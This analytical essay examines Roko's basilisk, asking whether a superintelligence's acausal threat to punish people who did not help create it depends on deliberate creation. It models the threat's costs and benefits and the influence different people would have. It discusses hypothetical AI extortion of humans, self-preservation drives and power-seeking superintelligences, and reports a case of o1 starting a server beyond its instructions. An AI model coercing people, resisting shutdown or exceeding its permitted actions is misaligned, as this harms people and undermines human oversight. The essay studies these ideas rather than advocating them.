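# Whether a future superintelligence's threat to punish non-helpers requires that it was created on purpose

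## The threat from a future AI, and the objection about its origin

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who did not help bring it into existence. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog whose members discuss reasoning, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. The AI is a superintelligence, meaning that it is far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. It cannot send anyone a demand before it exists, so the threat depends on people working out for themselves that it would punish those who did not help, and helping because they expect this. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely reading the argument supposedly put the reader in danger.

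A threat like this is called an acausal threat. The threatener never sends it, and it works, if at all, because the target predicts what the threatener would do. The agent's punishment policy is to punish people who knew it might exist and did not help create it, and those people are its targets.

One objection to the story is that the threat makes sense only if people set out to build the superintelligence. If it emerged by accident, the objection goes, there was never an effort to contribute to, so no one could have failed to help.

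### What Roko argued

Roko's own argument was narrower than most retellings. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, reproduces the central passage in its article *Roko's basilisk* and dates the post to 23 July 2010. Roko was writing for people who already gave money to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). The day before that post, he had written about the strain on altruists who want to give everything to that cause without neglecting the people they love.

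The AI he had in mind was benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would together want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown morally, rather than what they ask for today. "Coherent" here means that people's extrapolated wishes agree with one another. The Singularity Institute, the research organisation around Yudkowsky that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was still considering this proposal in 2010.

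Roko argued that a benevolent superintelligence would want to have come into existence as early as possible, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it could save many of them. Donors who understood existential risk could speed up its creation, and they would give more if they expected punishment for giving less than all of their disposable income. So the agent might have committed itself in advance to punishing those who gave less, and if a donor had died in the meantime, it could punish a simulation of them instead. People who had thought through this argument would make the best targets, because they had the best chance of modelling the agent's reasoning. Roko called this "oh-so-very utilitarian" and granted that it would be unjust.

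Oddly, people who had ignored existential risk altogether would enjoy the good future, while perhaps the less generous half of the donors would be in hell. Roko suggested that those donors could escape by buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give away the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the ticket wins in some branch of reality, so a donor could count this as full payment. Some months later, he put the probability of the danger at something like 1 in 500.

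Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Readers have often taken his post as an appeal for donations, and RationalWiki's summary leans that way, but Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) corrects this. When a commenter named Gerard pointed out that threats of torture would be more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than to bring in donations, Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace the proposed goal with one that ruled out negative incentives against the people trying to help.

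Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, writing that it had caused “actual psychological damage to at least some readers”. He also banned the subject from the site for about five years. Roko had reported that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko’s version was obviously wrong but feared that some unknown variant might work.

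Most people who examined the argument rejected it, mainly for reasons unrelated to how the AI comes about. The most common reason was that once the agent exists, punishing people cannot change the past, so it uses resources and achieves nothing. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014 and added that the agent would do even better by letting people believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out. He also doubted that any human knows enough about a future superintelligence to be vulnerable to this kind of blackmail. Other critics replied that a sensible target would refuse to give in, or that an AI built around human values would not torture anyone.

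Not everyone rejected the argument. One commenter under Bensinger's post argued that anyone who accepts a superintelligence with the power to torture, utilitarian values and the right sort of decision theory has already accepted Roko's conclusion. The reply was that an agent that can commit to carrying out threats should also be able to commit to ignoring them, although nobody had yet shown formally which decision theories allow which commitment. A later essay by the forum user Horosphere, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, defends the threat at length but concedes that the consensus on LessWrong is against it.

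### The decision theory behind the threat

Roko's argument seems confused from the start to many people because a future punishment cannot cause a past donation. That reaction fits causal decision theory, which says that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. But in some cases, agents who follow causal decision theory predictably end up poorer than agents who do not, and Roko's argument relies on those cases.

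In Newcomb's problem, a player can take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor who is almost always right foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal reasoning, the player should take both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. But if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, players who take both boxes win $11,000 on average, while those who take only the opaque box win $990,000. Taking only the opaque box wins more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

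The other case is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. In the version on LessWrong's reference page about the episode, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whichever move the other player makes, defecting pays more ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing), so a causal reasoner defects. But an exact copy reasons the same way, so both players will make the same move. Two causal reasoners therefore get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

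Yudkowsky’s timeless decision theory is an attempt to do better. An agent following it treats its choice as settling the output of a certain computation, wherever that computation happens to run. In the dilemma against a copy, the same computation runs in both heads, so the agent is really choosing between $10 and $1, and it cooperates. In Newcomb’s problem the computation ran once already, inside the predictor’s model of the player, so the agent takes the opaque box alone and finds the million. None of this requires the present to cause the past. With players who are not copies the conditions are stricter: both must follow the theory, and both must know this about each other. (The theory also remains somewhat unfinished. RationalWiki notes that Yudkowsky’s 120-page paper on it put off the formal statement.)

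The cryptographer Wei Dai went further with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on the policy that would have looked best before it learned its own situation. A story in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) illustrates this without naming the theory. God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, He will give a person $1 million, but only if that person would have handed over $5 on heads. It lands heads, and God asks for the $5. Most people keep their money, because they can no longer win the million. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $499,997.50 on average (half of a million, less half of $5), so an updateless agent pays. An agent following timeless decision theory, at least as people usually describe it, takes account of having seen heads and may well refuse.

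A superintelligence that already exists is in much the same position as the person who has seen heads. Any benefit the punishment policy could have brought was gained or lost long ago, so a causal reasoner drops the policy. An updateless agent sets aside everything it has learned, including that it exists, and asks whether the policy would have looked good in advance.

LessWrong's page illustrates how an acausal threat could work with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob will exist after Alice, and he will do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows this rule from Bob's source code, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob has never spoken to her. If Bob were a causal reasoner, the threat would fail, because Alice could see from his code that he would not spend effort responding to a decision already made. If he follows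 timeless or updateless decision theory, he can recognise that Alice's accurate model of him links her decision to his.

Bob wants money, and Alice is certain that he will exist one day, so the example doesn't depend on her helping to create him. Roko's story does depend on something like that, because his AI wanted people to help bring it into existence sooner.

### The objection, step by step

Critics of the threat have mostly asked whether the superintelligence would carry it out and whether anyone could know that it would. The objection about origin instead concerns how the superintelligence would come to exist. The objection is informal, with no named author or standard text, so the premises given here are a reconstruction. "Deliberate creation" means creation by people who aim to make a superintelligence. "Unplanned creation" means creation that nobody aimed at, whether the superintelligence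 is a by-product of other work or emerges spontaneously.

1. An agent has reason to make a threat only if the threat can change what its targets do.
2. Among the things people do before a superintelligence exists, the only ones it has reason to change are those that bear on its own creation.
3. People can do something that bears on the creation of a superintelligence only if someone is creating it deliberately.
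4. Therefore a superintelligence whose creation is unplanned has no reason to threaten people for not helping.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. The objection is also fairly modest, since it rules out only one motive for one kind of agent. An unplanned superintelligence might still be extremely dangerous for other reasons, and a planned one might have no interest in punishing anybody.

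The opening premise is hard to dispute if a threat is a means of influence. An agent that valued the suffering of non-helpers for its own sake would punish them whether or not this changed anything. But that is closer to revenge than to blackmail, and Roko's argument was about incentives.

The premise that limits the agent's interest to its own creation fits Roko's AI well enough, but it doesn't fit Bob, who wants money. If the premise is meant to describe what every superintelligence could want from people in its past, it needs an argument about what such an agent has to gain. It also has to cover when the agent is created, as well as whether it is. RationalWiki's summary describes the superintelligence as hypothetical but "inevitable". If that were literally true, help could not make it more likely to exist, but could still make it exist sooner. Roko's AI cared about existing sooner because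 more than 150,000 people die each day.

The objection depends mostly on the claim that people can affect the creation of a superintelligence only when somebody is creating it on purpose. This claim has to hold without exception. Even if accidents are usually harder to help along than projects, a small effect on the chance of existing might be enough for an agent that cares a great deal about existing. Participants in the older debate tended to assume the opposite without much discussion. Under Bensinger's post, one commenter imagines rival future AIs bidding for human support with better and better terms. "Roko's Judge" promises rewards on top of punishments, and "Roko's Discounter" asks for hardly any help in return. The commenter assumes that an AI's chance of existing depends entirely on the resources it can attract, and remarks in passing that it probably does, but this is the point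 in dispute for a superintelligence that nobody planned.

### What “intentional” and “coherent” can mean

"Intentional" has several meanings, and the objection seems stronger than it is when people confuse them. In the plainest sense, a superintelligence is created intentionally if someone sets out to make one. This is deliberate creation as defined above, and it leaves open which goals the machine ends up with. A laboratory could try to build a superintelligence, succeed, and find that it pursues a goal no one there chose.

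In a more demanding sense, creating an AI on purpose means intending to create this particular agent with these particular goals. Roko's original case met this condition, since the proposal he was attacking specified what the AI would pursue. Later versions of the threat do not require it. Horosphere's essay replaces the benevolent goal with nearly any aim whose fulfilment depends on the agent's existence. It requires only that humans (or aliens) created the agent "or at least" gave rise to it, so an agent that arose by accident would qualify.

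Someone might instead mean that there is a project outsiders can join by giving money, labour or political support. This is separate from what anyone intends to build. A secret military programme could aim to build a superintelligence without letting the public contribute. If an open project to improve machine translation unexpectedly produced a superintelligence, the public could have contributed even though nobody intended that result.

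Finally, the target might be the one who intends to create the agent. But a donor who gives out of fear wants to escape punishment, and would be glad to learn that the agent will never exist. A shopper whose purchases happen to fund the decisive research has no view on whether the agent should exist. If the agent cares only about coming into existence, the donor's money and the shopper's are equally useful to it.

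These distinctions bear directly on the premise about deliberate creation. What the objection needs to show is that nobody could have helped. What it starts from is that nobody was aiming at a superintelligence. The translation project, if such a thing could really happen, is a case where the starting point is true and the desired conclusion is false: nobody aimed at the result, and an extra engineer or an extra million dollars could still have brought it about sooner. So the premise cannot be true simply in virtue of what “unplanned” means. It would have to be a fact about the ways in which superintelligences can arise, and there might be some ways for which it holds and others for which it fails. (A complication is that people who contribute to an accident generally do not know that they are doing so, and the punishment policy applies only to people who knew the agent was possible. That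 is a problem about the targets’ knowledge, and a target can lack the relevant knowledge of a planned project too.)

The word "coherent" also needs care, because people who call a threat from an unplanned superintelligence incoherent may mean any of three things.

A superintelligence's threat to punish non-helpers can be described without contradiction even if nobody created it on purpose. Suppose it emerges by accident and punishes everyone who knew it might emerge and did nothing to bring it about. The punishment may make no sense, but the description is clear. We can also understand a man who threatens to sue his neighbour unless the neighbour stops the sun from setting. If the objection is that the threat is unintelligible, it is surely too strong.

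The problem with the man's threat is that it was not worth making, since the neighbour cannot do what he asks. The numbered premises, which concern an agent's reasons, support this objection. On these premises, an unplanned superintelligence would gain nothing from a punishment policy because there was nothing for its targets to do.

Or the complaint may be that the threat is not credible, meaning that the target has no good reason to expect it to be carried out. Suppose a robber says he will blow up himself and the bank unless the cashier hands over $5. If she believed him, she would pay, so the threat would be worth making. But she has no reason to believe that he would die over $5. Yudkowsky's point that the agent gains nothing by punishing people after the fact is a complaint of this kind, and it applies equally to a superintelligence that people created on purpose.

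## What the threatening agent has to gain

Someone who makes a successful threat loses very little, because she has to carry it out only against people who refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when threats are feasible, starts with an example. Two people own $10,000 each, and one of them has a button that would destroy all of the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Assuming she would follow through, she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses, so the threat is worth making whenever the chance that he pays is better than one in three.

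A superintelligence with a punishment policy must also weigh what it gains from a threat against what it loses by carrying it out, but it does not receive what the victim gives up. A frightened donor might donate $1,000, but the agent gets only a slightly better chance of existing, or nothing if the money made no difference. It has to spend resources punishing a refusal only if it comes to exist despite that refusal.

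### A model with one target

The following model is an invented illustration, with one agent, one target and five quantities:

- p, the baseline: the probability that the agent comes to exist without the target's help
- δ, the target's influence: how much the target's help raises that probability
- s, the target's responsiveness: the probability that the target helps if, and only if, the agent's policy is to punish
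- V: what existing is worth to the agent
- k: what it costs the agent to punish the target

An updateless agent judges its policies in advance. If its policy is never to punish, the target does not help, the agent exists with probability p, and the policy is worth pV. (Someone who would help anyway makes no difference to the comparison, so the model leaves such people out.)

If its policy is to punish, there are two cases. With probability s the target helps. The agent then exists with probability p + δ and has nobody to punish, which is worth (p + δ)V. With probability 1 − s the target does not help. The agent then exists with probability p and has to pay for the punishment, which is worth p(V − k). Altogether the punishment policy is worth

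s(p + δ)V + (1 − s)p(V − k).

Subtracting pV, the value of never punishing, leaves sδV − (1 − s)pk. So punishing pays only if

sδV > (1 − s)pk.

The left side is the agent's expected gain, which is the chance that the threat changes what the target does, times how much that change raises the agent's chance of existing, times how much existing is worth to the agent. The right side is the agent's expected loss, which is the chance that the target holds out, times the chance that the agent exists anyway, times what the agent loses by carrying out the punishment.

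Suppose the agent has an even chance of existing without the target's help (p = 0.5), one target in a hundred responds to threats (s = 0.01), and punishing loses the agent a billionth of what existence is worth to it (k = V/1,000,000,000). The policy is then worthwhile if the target's help raises the agent's chance of existing by more than about 5 in 100 million (δ). If help raises that chance by one in a million, the expected gain is about twenty times the expected loss. If help raises it by one in 100 million, the expected loss is about five times the expected gain. If help makes no difference (δ = 0), the expected gain is zero, so the policy fails for any positive k.

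Suppose $10 billion would raise the agent's chance of existing from zero to one half, and every dollar counted equally. A gift of $1,000 would then raise that chance by 5 in 100 million, which puts the donor almost exactly at the threshold.

The threshold for δ depends heavily on the other numbers. If only one target in a million responds, δ has to exceed about 1 in 2,000, which is more influence than almost anyone has over anything of this size. The agent might also lose much more than a billionth of V by carrying out the punishment. A superintelligence that tortures people might provoke other superintelligences. If it expected their retaliation to destroy a millionth of everything it had, δ would have to be above about 1 in 20,000 (with s back at one in a hundred). If the agent has to use resources to find out who helped, it loses those resources even when the threat succeeds.

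The model also assumes that nobody reacts to the threat by working against the agent. The commenter who told Roko to expect a mob rather than donations was questioning this assumption, which matters more than the resources used for punishment. An obstructor lowers the agent's chance of existing, so the agent loses a share of V, which in this example is a billion times larger than k. If the threat creates as many obstructors as helpers, and both groups are equally effective, the agent gains nothing from the threat and still uses resources on the punishments.

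### What the target has to fear

The target has a different sum to do. Let c be what helping costs her, h the harm the punishment would do to her, and q the chance that the agent, if it exists, carries the punishment out. If she refuses, she suffers h only if the agent exists without her help and also follows through, so her expected loss is pqh. Leaving aside whatever else the agent's existence would do to her, a self-interested target helps only if

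c < pqh.

Suppose she considers the punishment as bad as losing $1 million, gives the agent an even chance of existing, and thinks that if it exists, there is a 1 percent chance it would carry out the threat. Her expected loss is $5,000, so she would pay up to that amount to be safe. She would pay the same whether or not her money affected the agent's chances of existing, provided the agent counted it as help.

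So her fear depends on p, while the agent's motive for threatening her depends on δ. An agent that is almost sure to exist whatever she does can be terrifying, but it has no reason to threaten her if she cannot affect its creation. Suppose instead that only she will ever know how to build the agent. Her influence is then as large as it could be, and the agent would gain a great deal by frightening her. But p is zero, because if she burns her notes the agent will never exist and so can't punish her.

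This is less lopsided when p is small but above zero, because the agent can make up for a low p by threatening something worse, whereas no amount of harm makes up for p = 0. If p were one in a million and q were still 1 percent, a target who had to give up $1,000 would need to regard the punishment as equivalent to losing more than $100 billion. Torture by a superintelligence could well be that bad. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists conditions for extortion to work well, one of which is that the threat should hurt the victim much more than it hurts the threatener. A superintelligence that can simulate and torture people using few resources seems to satisfy this easily.

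The two calculations are also connected, even though p and δ appear in separate inequalities. The agent's s depends partly on the target's fear, because if p is too low to frighten her, she doesn't respond and s falls to zero. The target's q should also depend partly on the agent's motive. If she understands the agent's position and sees that her help would have made no difference, she should conclude that a policy of punishing her would not have been worth adopting. Unless she thinks the agent punishes people for some other reason, she should then put q at or near zero and stop worrying. Someone who fears an agent she cannot influence has therefore probably overestimated q, even if she is right that the agent will exist.

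The threat needs both p and δ to be above zero, and neither measures whether anybody was trying to build a superintelligence. Both could be positive for an accident that depends on what many people happen to do, while a determined project might have a high p but a δ of zero because it would succeed with or without the target's money. Intention can still matter indirectly, by changing how much influence people have, but anyone raising the objection then has to show that δ stays below the threshold whenever creation is unplanned.

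### If the agent is inevitable

If the superintelligence is inevitable, as in some retellings, then p = 1 and the target's expected loss rises to qh. Her help can then only give the agent an earlier start.

Suppose her help would make it arrive t years earlier, and each extra year is worth v to it. The gain from a successful threat is now tv, which takes the place of δV. Since the agent is certain to exist, it also has to punish every target who holds out, and the policy pays only if

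stv > (1 − s)k.

If one target in a hundred responds, the agent has to gain more than 99 times as much from each target who helps as it loses by punishing each one who doesn't. If punishing a target loses it as much value as one second of existence provides, each helper would have to bring its creation forward by more than 99 seconds.

The agent gains from threatening people only if starting earlier is worth something to it. If it expects to run until the universe can no longer support it, starting a year earlier gives it an additional year. An agent that will run for exactly a thousand years whenever it starts gains no time by starting earlier, though it might still prefer an early start if it has something urgent to do. If both the agent's arrival and its date are fixed, nothing can bring the start forward, so t is zero and the agent has no motive to make the threat.

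People might be bound to create a superintelligence by accident eventually and still be able to affect when it happens.

### Which agents would value having been created

So far V and v have been positive by assumption. Whether they really are depends on what the agent wants.

Roko's benevolent agent has a clear reason to want to be created early. If it could prevent all of the roughly 150,000 deaths that happen each day, bringing its creation forward by one second would save between one and two lives. But a benevolent agent must also count the target's suffering as a harm. Suppose it considers the punishment as bad as one death, and again only one target in a hundred responds. It must then expect each successful threat to save more than 99 lives, which means bringing its creation forward by about 57 seconds. If the punishment is as bad as a thousand deaths, as prolonged torture might be,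 the requirement rises to about 16 hours. One extra worker on a ten-year project with 10,000 equally productive people would bring the end forward by almost nine hours, if the work divided evenly. So on this arithmetic, a benevolent agent might have a reason to threaten that worker with a mild punishment, but not with torture.

People disagree about how much a benevolent agent should care about speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the point of view of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours moving even sooner. Bostrom explicitly sets aside simulations and other "arcane considerations", so his paper doesn't support the punishment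 story itself. But an agent that shared his outlook would put a high value on each year gained.

An agent that cares equally about everyone who could ever live would mainly want people to have been careful. If a good future would last a billion years, with each year about as good as any other, a year's delay loses a billionth of its value, while raising the chance of that future by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. Such an agent might not count somebody who rushed its creation as having helped.

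V measures how much better things go with the agent than without it, so a benevolent agent may have little to gain from people having helped it in particular. If this superintelligence had never existed, another one just as kind might have come along a month later, and what the agent cares about would have happened anyway. A benevolent agent has the most to gain if the alternative to it is something much worse, or nothing.

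A power-seeking agent is less likely to regard a rival as a good substitute. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay about machines taking over the roles of corporations and governments, describes a scenario it calls unlikely, in which a lawless superintelligence heads a state. This agent wants to have existed as early as possible "for competitive advantage", and it threatens anyone who knew it might exist and did not work to bring it about. The essay uses a government because governments make their own laws and sometimes resort to torture when they think their survival is at stake.

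If the agent wants a competitive advantage, only its arrival time relative to its rivals matters. Someone who publishes a discovery that every laboratory can use might bring the whole field forward by a year without giving this agent any advantage. The essay says that people who try to align AI with human purposes, or who advise caution, are putting themselves at risk. But if their caution slowed all the competitors equally, it would not have harmed a purely competitive agent.

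An agent will value its own creation if it has a goal about the world at large and expects to serve that goal better than whatever would exist in its place. It doesn't have to be benevolent or want power. For example, suppose a machine wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. When it compares policies from the standpoint of not yet existing, it will expect few paperclips in the futures without it, so V will be large.

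Other goals leave V at zero. A machine might want only to keep a power grid stable while the machine is running. If nobody had built it, it would not have failed at this goal, so it has no reason to prefer futures in which it exists. The left-hand side of the inequality is then zero, however much the target could have affected the machine's creation.

A strong drive to survive is poor evidence that an agent would adopt a punishment policy, though people sometimes infer one from the other. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep existing, because it can't pursue the goal once somebody has switched it off. But an agent could have this reason to protect its future without ever considering whether its past should have gone differently. The grid controller might resist being switched off tonight because it has a job to do tomorrow, and still be indifferent to whether anyone built it. An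 agent that follows causal decision theory will guard its future and ignore its past, whatever its goals are.

None of this depends on whether anyone created the agent deliberately. A laboratory could set out to build a superintelligence and give it the grid controller's modest goal, and an accident could produce the paperclip maximiser. (Developers who choose a goal on purpose may be more likely to choose an ambitious one, but that is a guess about developers.)

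The paperclip maximiser is also a problem for the premise that an agent has reason to change only earlier acts that affect its own creation. The maximiser might want people to have left more iron in the ground. Suppose a target's restraint would be worth B to the agent, if the agent exists. A policy of punishing wasteful people is then worthwhile only if sB is greater than (1 − s)k. Neither p nor δ affects this comparison, because the agent gains and loses only in the futures where it exists. So an accidental superintelligence whose creation nobody could have influenced might still have something to gain from threatening people in its past. That threat would be about iron, however, so it doesn't support the threat to punish people for not helping create the agent.

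### Deterrence and desert

In the model, the agent punishes as a deterrent. It adopts the policy because doing so might change what people do, and having to carry out the punishments is a drawback for the agent. People also punish because they think someone deserves it. That kind of punishment requires blame, so the person must have done something wrong or failed to do something she should have done.

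A threat can work on someone who has done nothing wrong. A robber who points a gun at a cashier doesn't think she is to blame, and the threat works because she can open the till. The objection about origin gets some of its force from the word "failed", since saying that people failed to help usually implies that they should have helped. If there was no project, nobody asked for their support and they neglected no duty, so it seems absurd to hold them responsible. This is a persuasive argument that they don't deserve punishment, but it doesn't show that an agent would gain nothing by threatening them.

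If the target could not have done anything to help, threatening her would be pointless and she would not deserve punishment. This is probably why the objection seems obviously right to people who picture a superintelligence appearing out of nowhere.

A superintelligence could gain from threatening someone even if nobody created it on purpose, as long as that person had some influence over whether it came to exist. Suppose an engineer notices a software fault that could develop into a superintelligence. Nobody wants this to happen, and he can either repair the fault or leave it alone. Repairing it would not be wrong by any ordinary standard. But an agent that would have come out of that fault, and that valued existing, would have gained a great deal from frightening him into leaving it alone. Helping the agent here means not preventing it from existing, but this doesn't change how much the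 agent would gain. The engineer would also need some reason to be afraid, such as a chance that a similar fault elsewhere would produce the same agent anyway.

The reverse can happen too. A man might spend his life trying to stop a superintelligence, with no hope of success, and the superintelligence might hate him for it. If nothing he could have done would have affected its creation, punishing him would be revenge, since it could not be part of a policy that would have benefited the superintelligence. The essay on Edge describes something like this when it says that dictatorships tend not to be kind to those who tried to prevent them. Dictators also punish old enemies to frighten new ones who might still overthrow them. That works by ordinary cause and effect on people who are alive to see it, and a superintelligence with nobody left to fear would not have this motive.

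*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from retaliation. An extortionist threatens to make the victim worse off than she would otherwise have been unless she hands something over, while retaliation is a response to something harmful or uncooperative the other side did. By that definition the punishment policy is extortion, because a target who gets on with her life has not harmed the agent. People who interpret the threat as retaliation will look for an offence, and they will not find one if the agent was created by accident.

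A law that punishes people who do not help in an emergency is an awkward case for the distinction in the same analysis. If a selfish bystander would by default have walked past, the law technically extorts help from him, although most people have reason to support it because they might one day need rescuing. The law is morally very different from Roko's story, but it also shows that a threat can make sense when it concerns something nobody intended. If a swimmer gets into difficulty by accident and there is no rescue project for the bystander to join, the threat of a penalty can still serve its purpose because he is near the water and can swim.

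## Four ways a superintelligence could come about, and who could influence each

A superintelligence could come about in four ways. Its makers might choose its goals and build it to pursue them. They might set out to build a superintelligence but end up with one whose goals nobody chose. It might be a by-product of work on something else, or it might emerge with no relevant project anywhere. In the last two cases nobody is trying to build a superintelligence, and whether people can affect its creation depends on which case it is.

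In each case, the threat can work only if somebody can affect the agent's chance of existing and can tell which of her acts would raise it and which would lower it. A threat can make her try to help, but if her attempts are as likely to hinder the agent as to help it, the agent gains nothing on average by threatening her.

### Makers who choose the goals

Roko's AI belongs here. The institute he was writing about was considering a particular goal for a superintelligence, and outsiders could influence the outcome by giving money, working there, or arguing for a different goal, as Roko did. Funding a project with a published goal normally makes an agent with that goal more likely. A donation could backfire, for instance by alarming a rival who then finishes first, but the donor would have good reason to expect it to help.

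Outsiders have the most influence when the project is small and short of money. A gift of $1,000 to an institute with ten employees might pay for a few days of work that nobody would otherwise have done. A government programme with a budget of $100 billion could already afford anything the same gift would buy. An outsider cannot give anything to a secret programme. Her taxes may pay for a tiny part of it, but if she stopped paying them, the government would find the money elsewhere. She could try to expose the programme, but she would not know whether that would shut it down or lead ministers to speed it up.

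So the makers of a secret superintelligence could settle every detail of its goals, and it would still have almost nothing to gain from threatening the public. (It could gain a good deal from threatening an engineer on the inside who was thinking of resigning.)

In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan found dangerous AI plausible only because "many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". One of his readers noticed a tension between this and Caplan's earlier agreement that a paperclip maximiser would try to gain control of resources and hide its real thoughts from its programmers, without anyone wanting it to. If it would, a dangerous AI seems easy to make by accident. Another reader pointed out that every large computer program has had bugs.

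### Makers who get goals they did not choose

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that even a deliberate project would now produce an agent with goals nobody picked. They base this on the claim that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains how developers grow an AI system. They start with billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns an input into an output. The weights are random at first, so the outputs are useless. Each time the system gives an answer, an automated procedure adjusts every weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions, the system gives intelligent answers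 fairly reliably.

Engineers write the training procedure and understand it well, but nobody writes the finished weights. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the result as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in a television interview quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *The Problem*, saying that people had designed the learning algorithm, which was a bit like designing the principle of evolution.

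This matters mostly because training a system to behave well may not reliably make it want to behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it does, and their main evidence is an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, and those people inherited a liking for sweetness. Their descendants now satisfy it with sucralose, which contains no energy. Similarly, developers who reward a system whenever people express approval might produce one that wants something which merely accompanied approval during training. Once the system had more power over its surroundings, it might pursue that thing whether or not people approved. *The Problem* also argues that developers do not know how to instil even a bad or incomplete goal of their own choosing. If so, nobody can currently build an agent to a specification, as Roko's case requires.

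Reason magazine's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the premise. It argues that a language model only predicts the next element in a sequence, while the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are conventional software that engineers design. If so, the makers still choose the goals. One of the book's own examples casts some doubt on this reply. OpenAI's model o1 was given the task of retrieving files by breaking into computer systems, but its programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port and started the server itself, which nobody had trained or asked it to do. But it did this to finish the task that people had given it, so the example is decent evidence that developers don't choose all of a system's methods, and weaker evidence that they don't choose its goals.

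People can influence whether a grown superintelligence exists without choosing its goals. Researchers can solve problems that are delaying the work, investors and customers can pay for training, and governments can permit or forbid it. Most of these people can tell whether they are making some superintelligence more likely, but they have much less idea which one. A donor who supports one laboratory against another may only be replacing one possible agent with another. Someone who works out how to give AI systems chosen goals makes an agent with unchosen goals less likely, so such an agent would count her as an opponent even if she worked alongside its creators.

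It may seem that no such agent could have a motive for threats, because nobody could have been helping it in particular. The model of the agent's gains and losses suggests otherwise. A punishment policy pays only if sδV > (1 − s)pk, and dividing both sides by spV gives

δ/p > (1 − s)k/(sV).

If one target in a hundred responds and the punishment loses the agent a billionth of V, the right-hand side is about one in ten million. So help has to raise the agent's chance of existing by at least one ten-millionth of its previous value.

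Suppose that training could produce any of 1,000 different goals with equal probability, and that the chance of getting some superintelligence is one half. Each of the 1,000 possible agents then has a baseline chance of 1 in 2,000. A researcher whose work raises the overall chance by 1 in 100,000 raises each agent's chance by only 1 in 100 million. That is still a relative increase of 1 in 50,000, which is 200 times what the policy requires. The relative increase would be the same if there were only one possible agent, because spreading the probability over 1,000 goals divides both δ and p by 1,000.

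However, the target's fear does shrink. In the earlier example, a woman who considered the punishment as bad as losing $1 million would have paid up to $5,000 to avoid it. If only one of the 1,000 possible agents would threaten her, she would pay up to $5, and she might well ignore a threat that small. If all of them would, she would again pay up to $5,000. An agent could count on the larger figure only if it had some reason to think the others would decide as it did.

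### By-products of other work

A company might train a large model to plan deliveries and find that it had become better than people at nearly everything. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected something similar. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the decisive event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He also thought that better networks and interfaces could lead to superhuman intelligence by making people and computers more capable together. He added that, in most cases, the developers of these tools do not recognise that they are advancing superhuman intelligence.

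A huge number of people could influence an accident like this, because ordinary commercial work supplies the conditions for it. Most of them could not tell, even after long thought, whether their work makes the accident more or less likely. For example, a programmer who fixes a fault in the delivery software might bring the breakthrough closer, or might make the existing software good enough that the company never trains the larger model.

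Better computer chips could lead to a superintelligence that nobody involved wanted. Vinge wrote that progress in intelligent computers, networks and interfaces depends in large part on better hardware. An investor who pays for a factory that makes faster chips wants a return on her money, and the factory's customers may want weather forecasts and video games. But cheaper computing lets more people run larger experiments, and one of those might produce a superintelligence. The investor could still work out that her money makes this more likely, and a superintelligence that valued existing could have gained from a policy of frightening investors like her into spending more.

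The chip investor makes an accidental superintelligence more likely although nobody intends to create one, whereas the taxpayer who unknowingly supports a secret programme can do nothing about the superintelligence that its makers intend to create.

AI systems might also build a superintelligence themselves, with little human direction. Developers who meant only to speed up their own research might find that their systems had built something far more capable than the developers had planned. Deliberate creation means creation by people who aim at a superintelligence, so this case counts as unplanned even if the earlier systems were aiming at one. A definition that also counts an AI's aims would be reasonable, but adopting it would not change how much influence anyone has.

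People's influence depends on how much of the work is left for them. An extra researcher contributes less when AI systems could have done her job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives some idea of how much the company's researchers already depend on such systems. When researchers were asked a hypothetical question about what they would trade to keep the best coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) for three months, their median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount.

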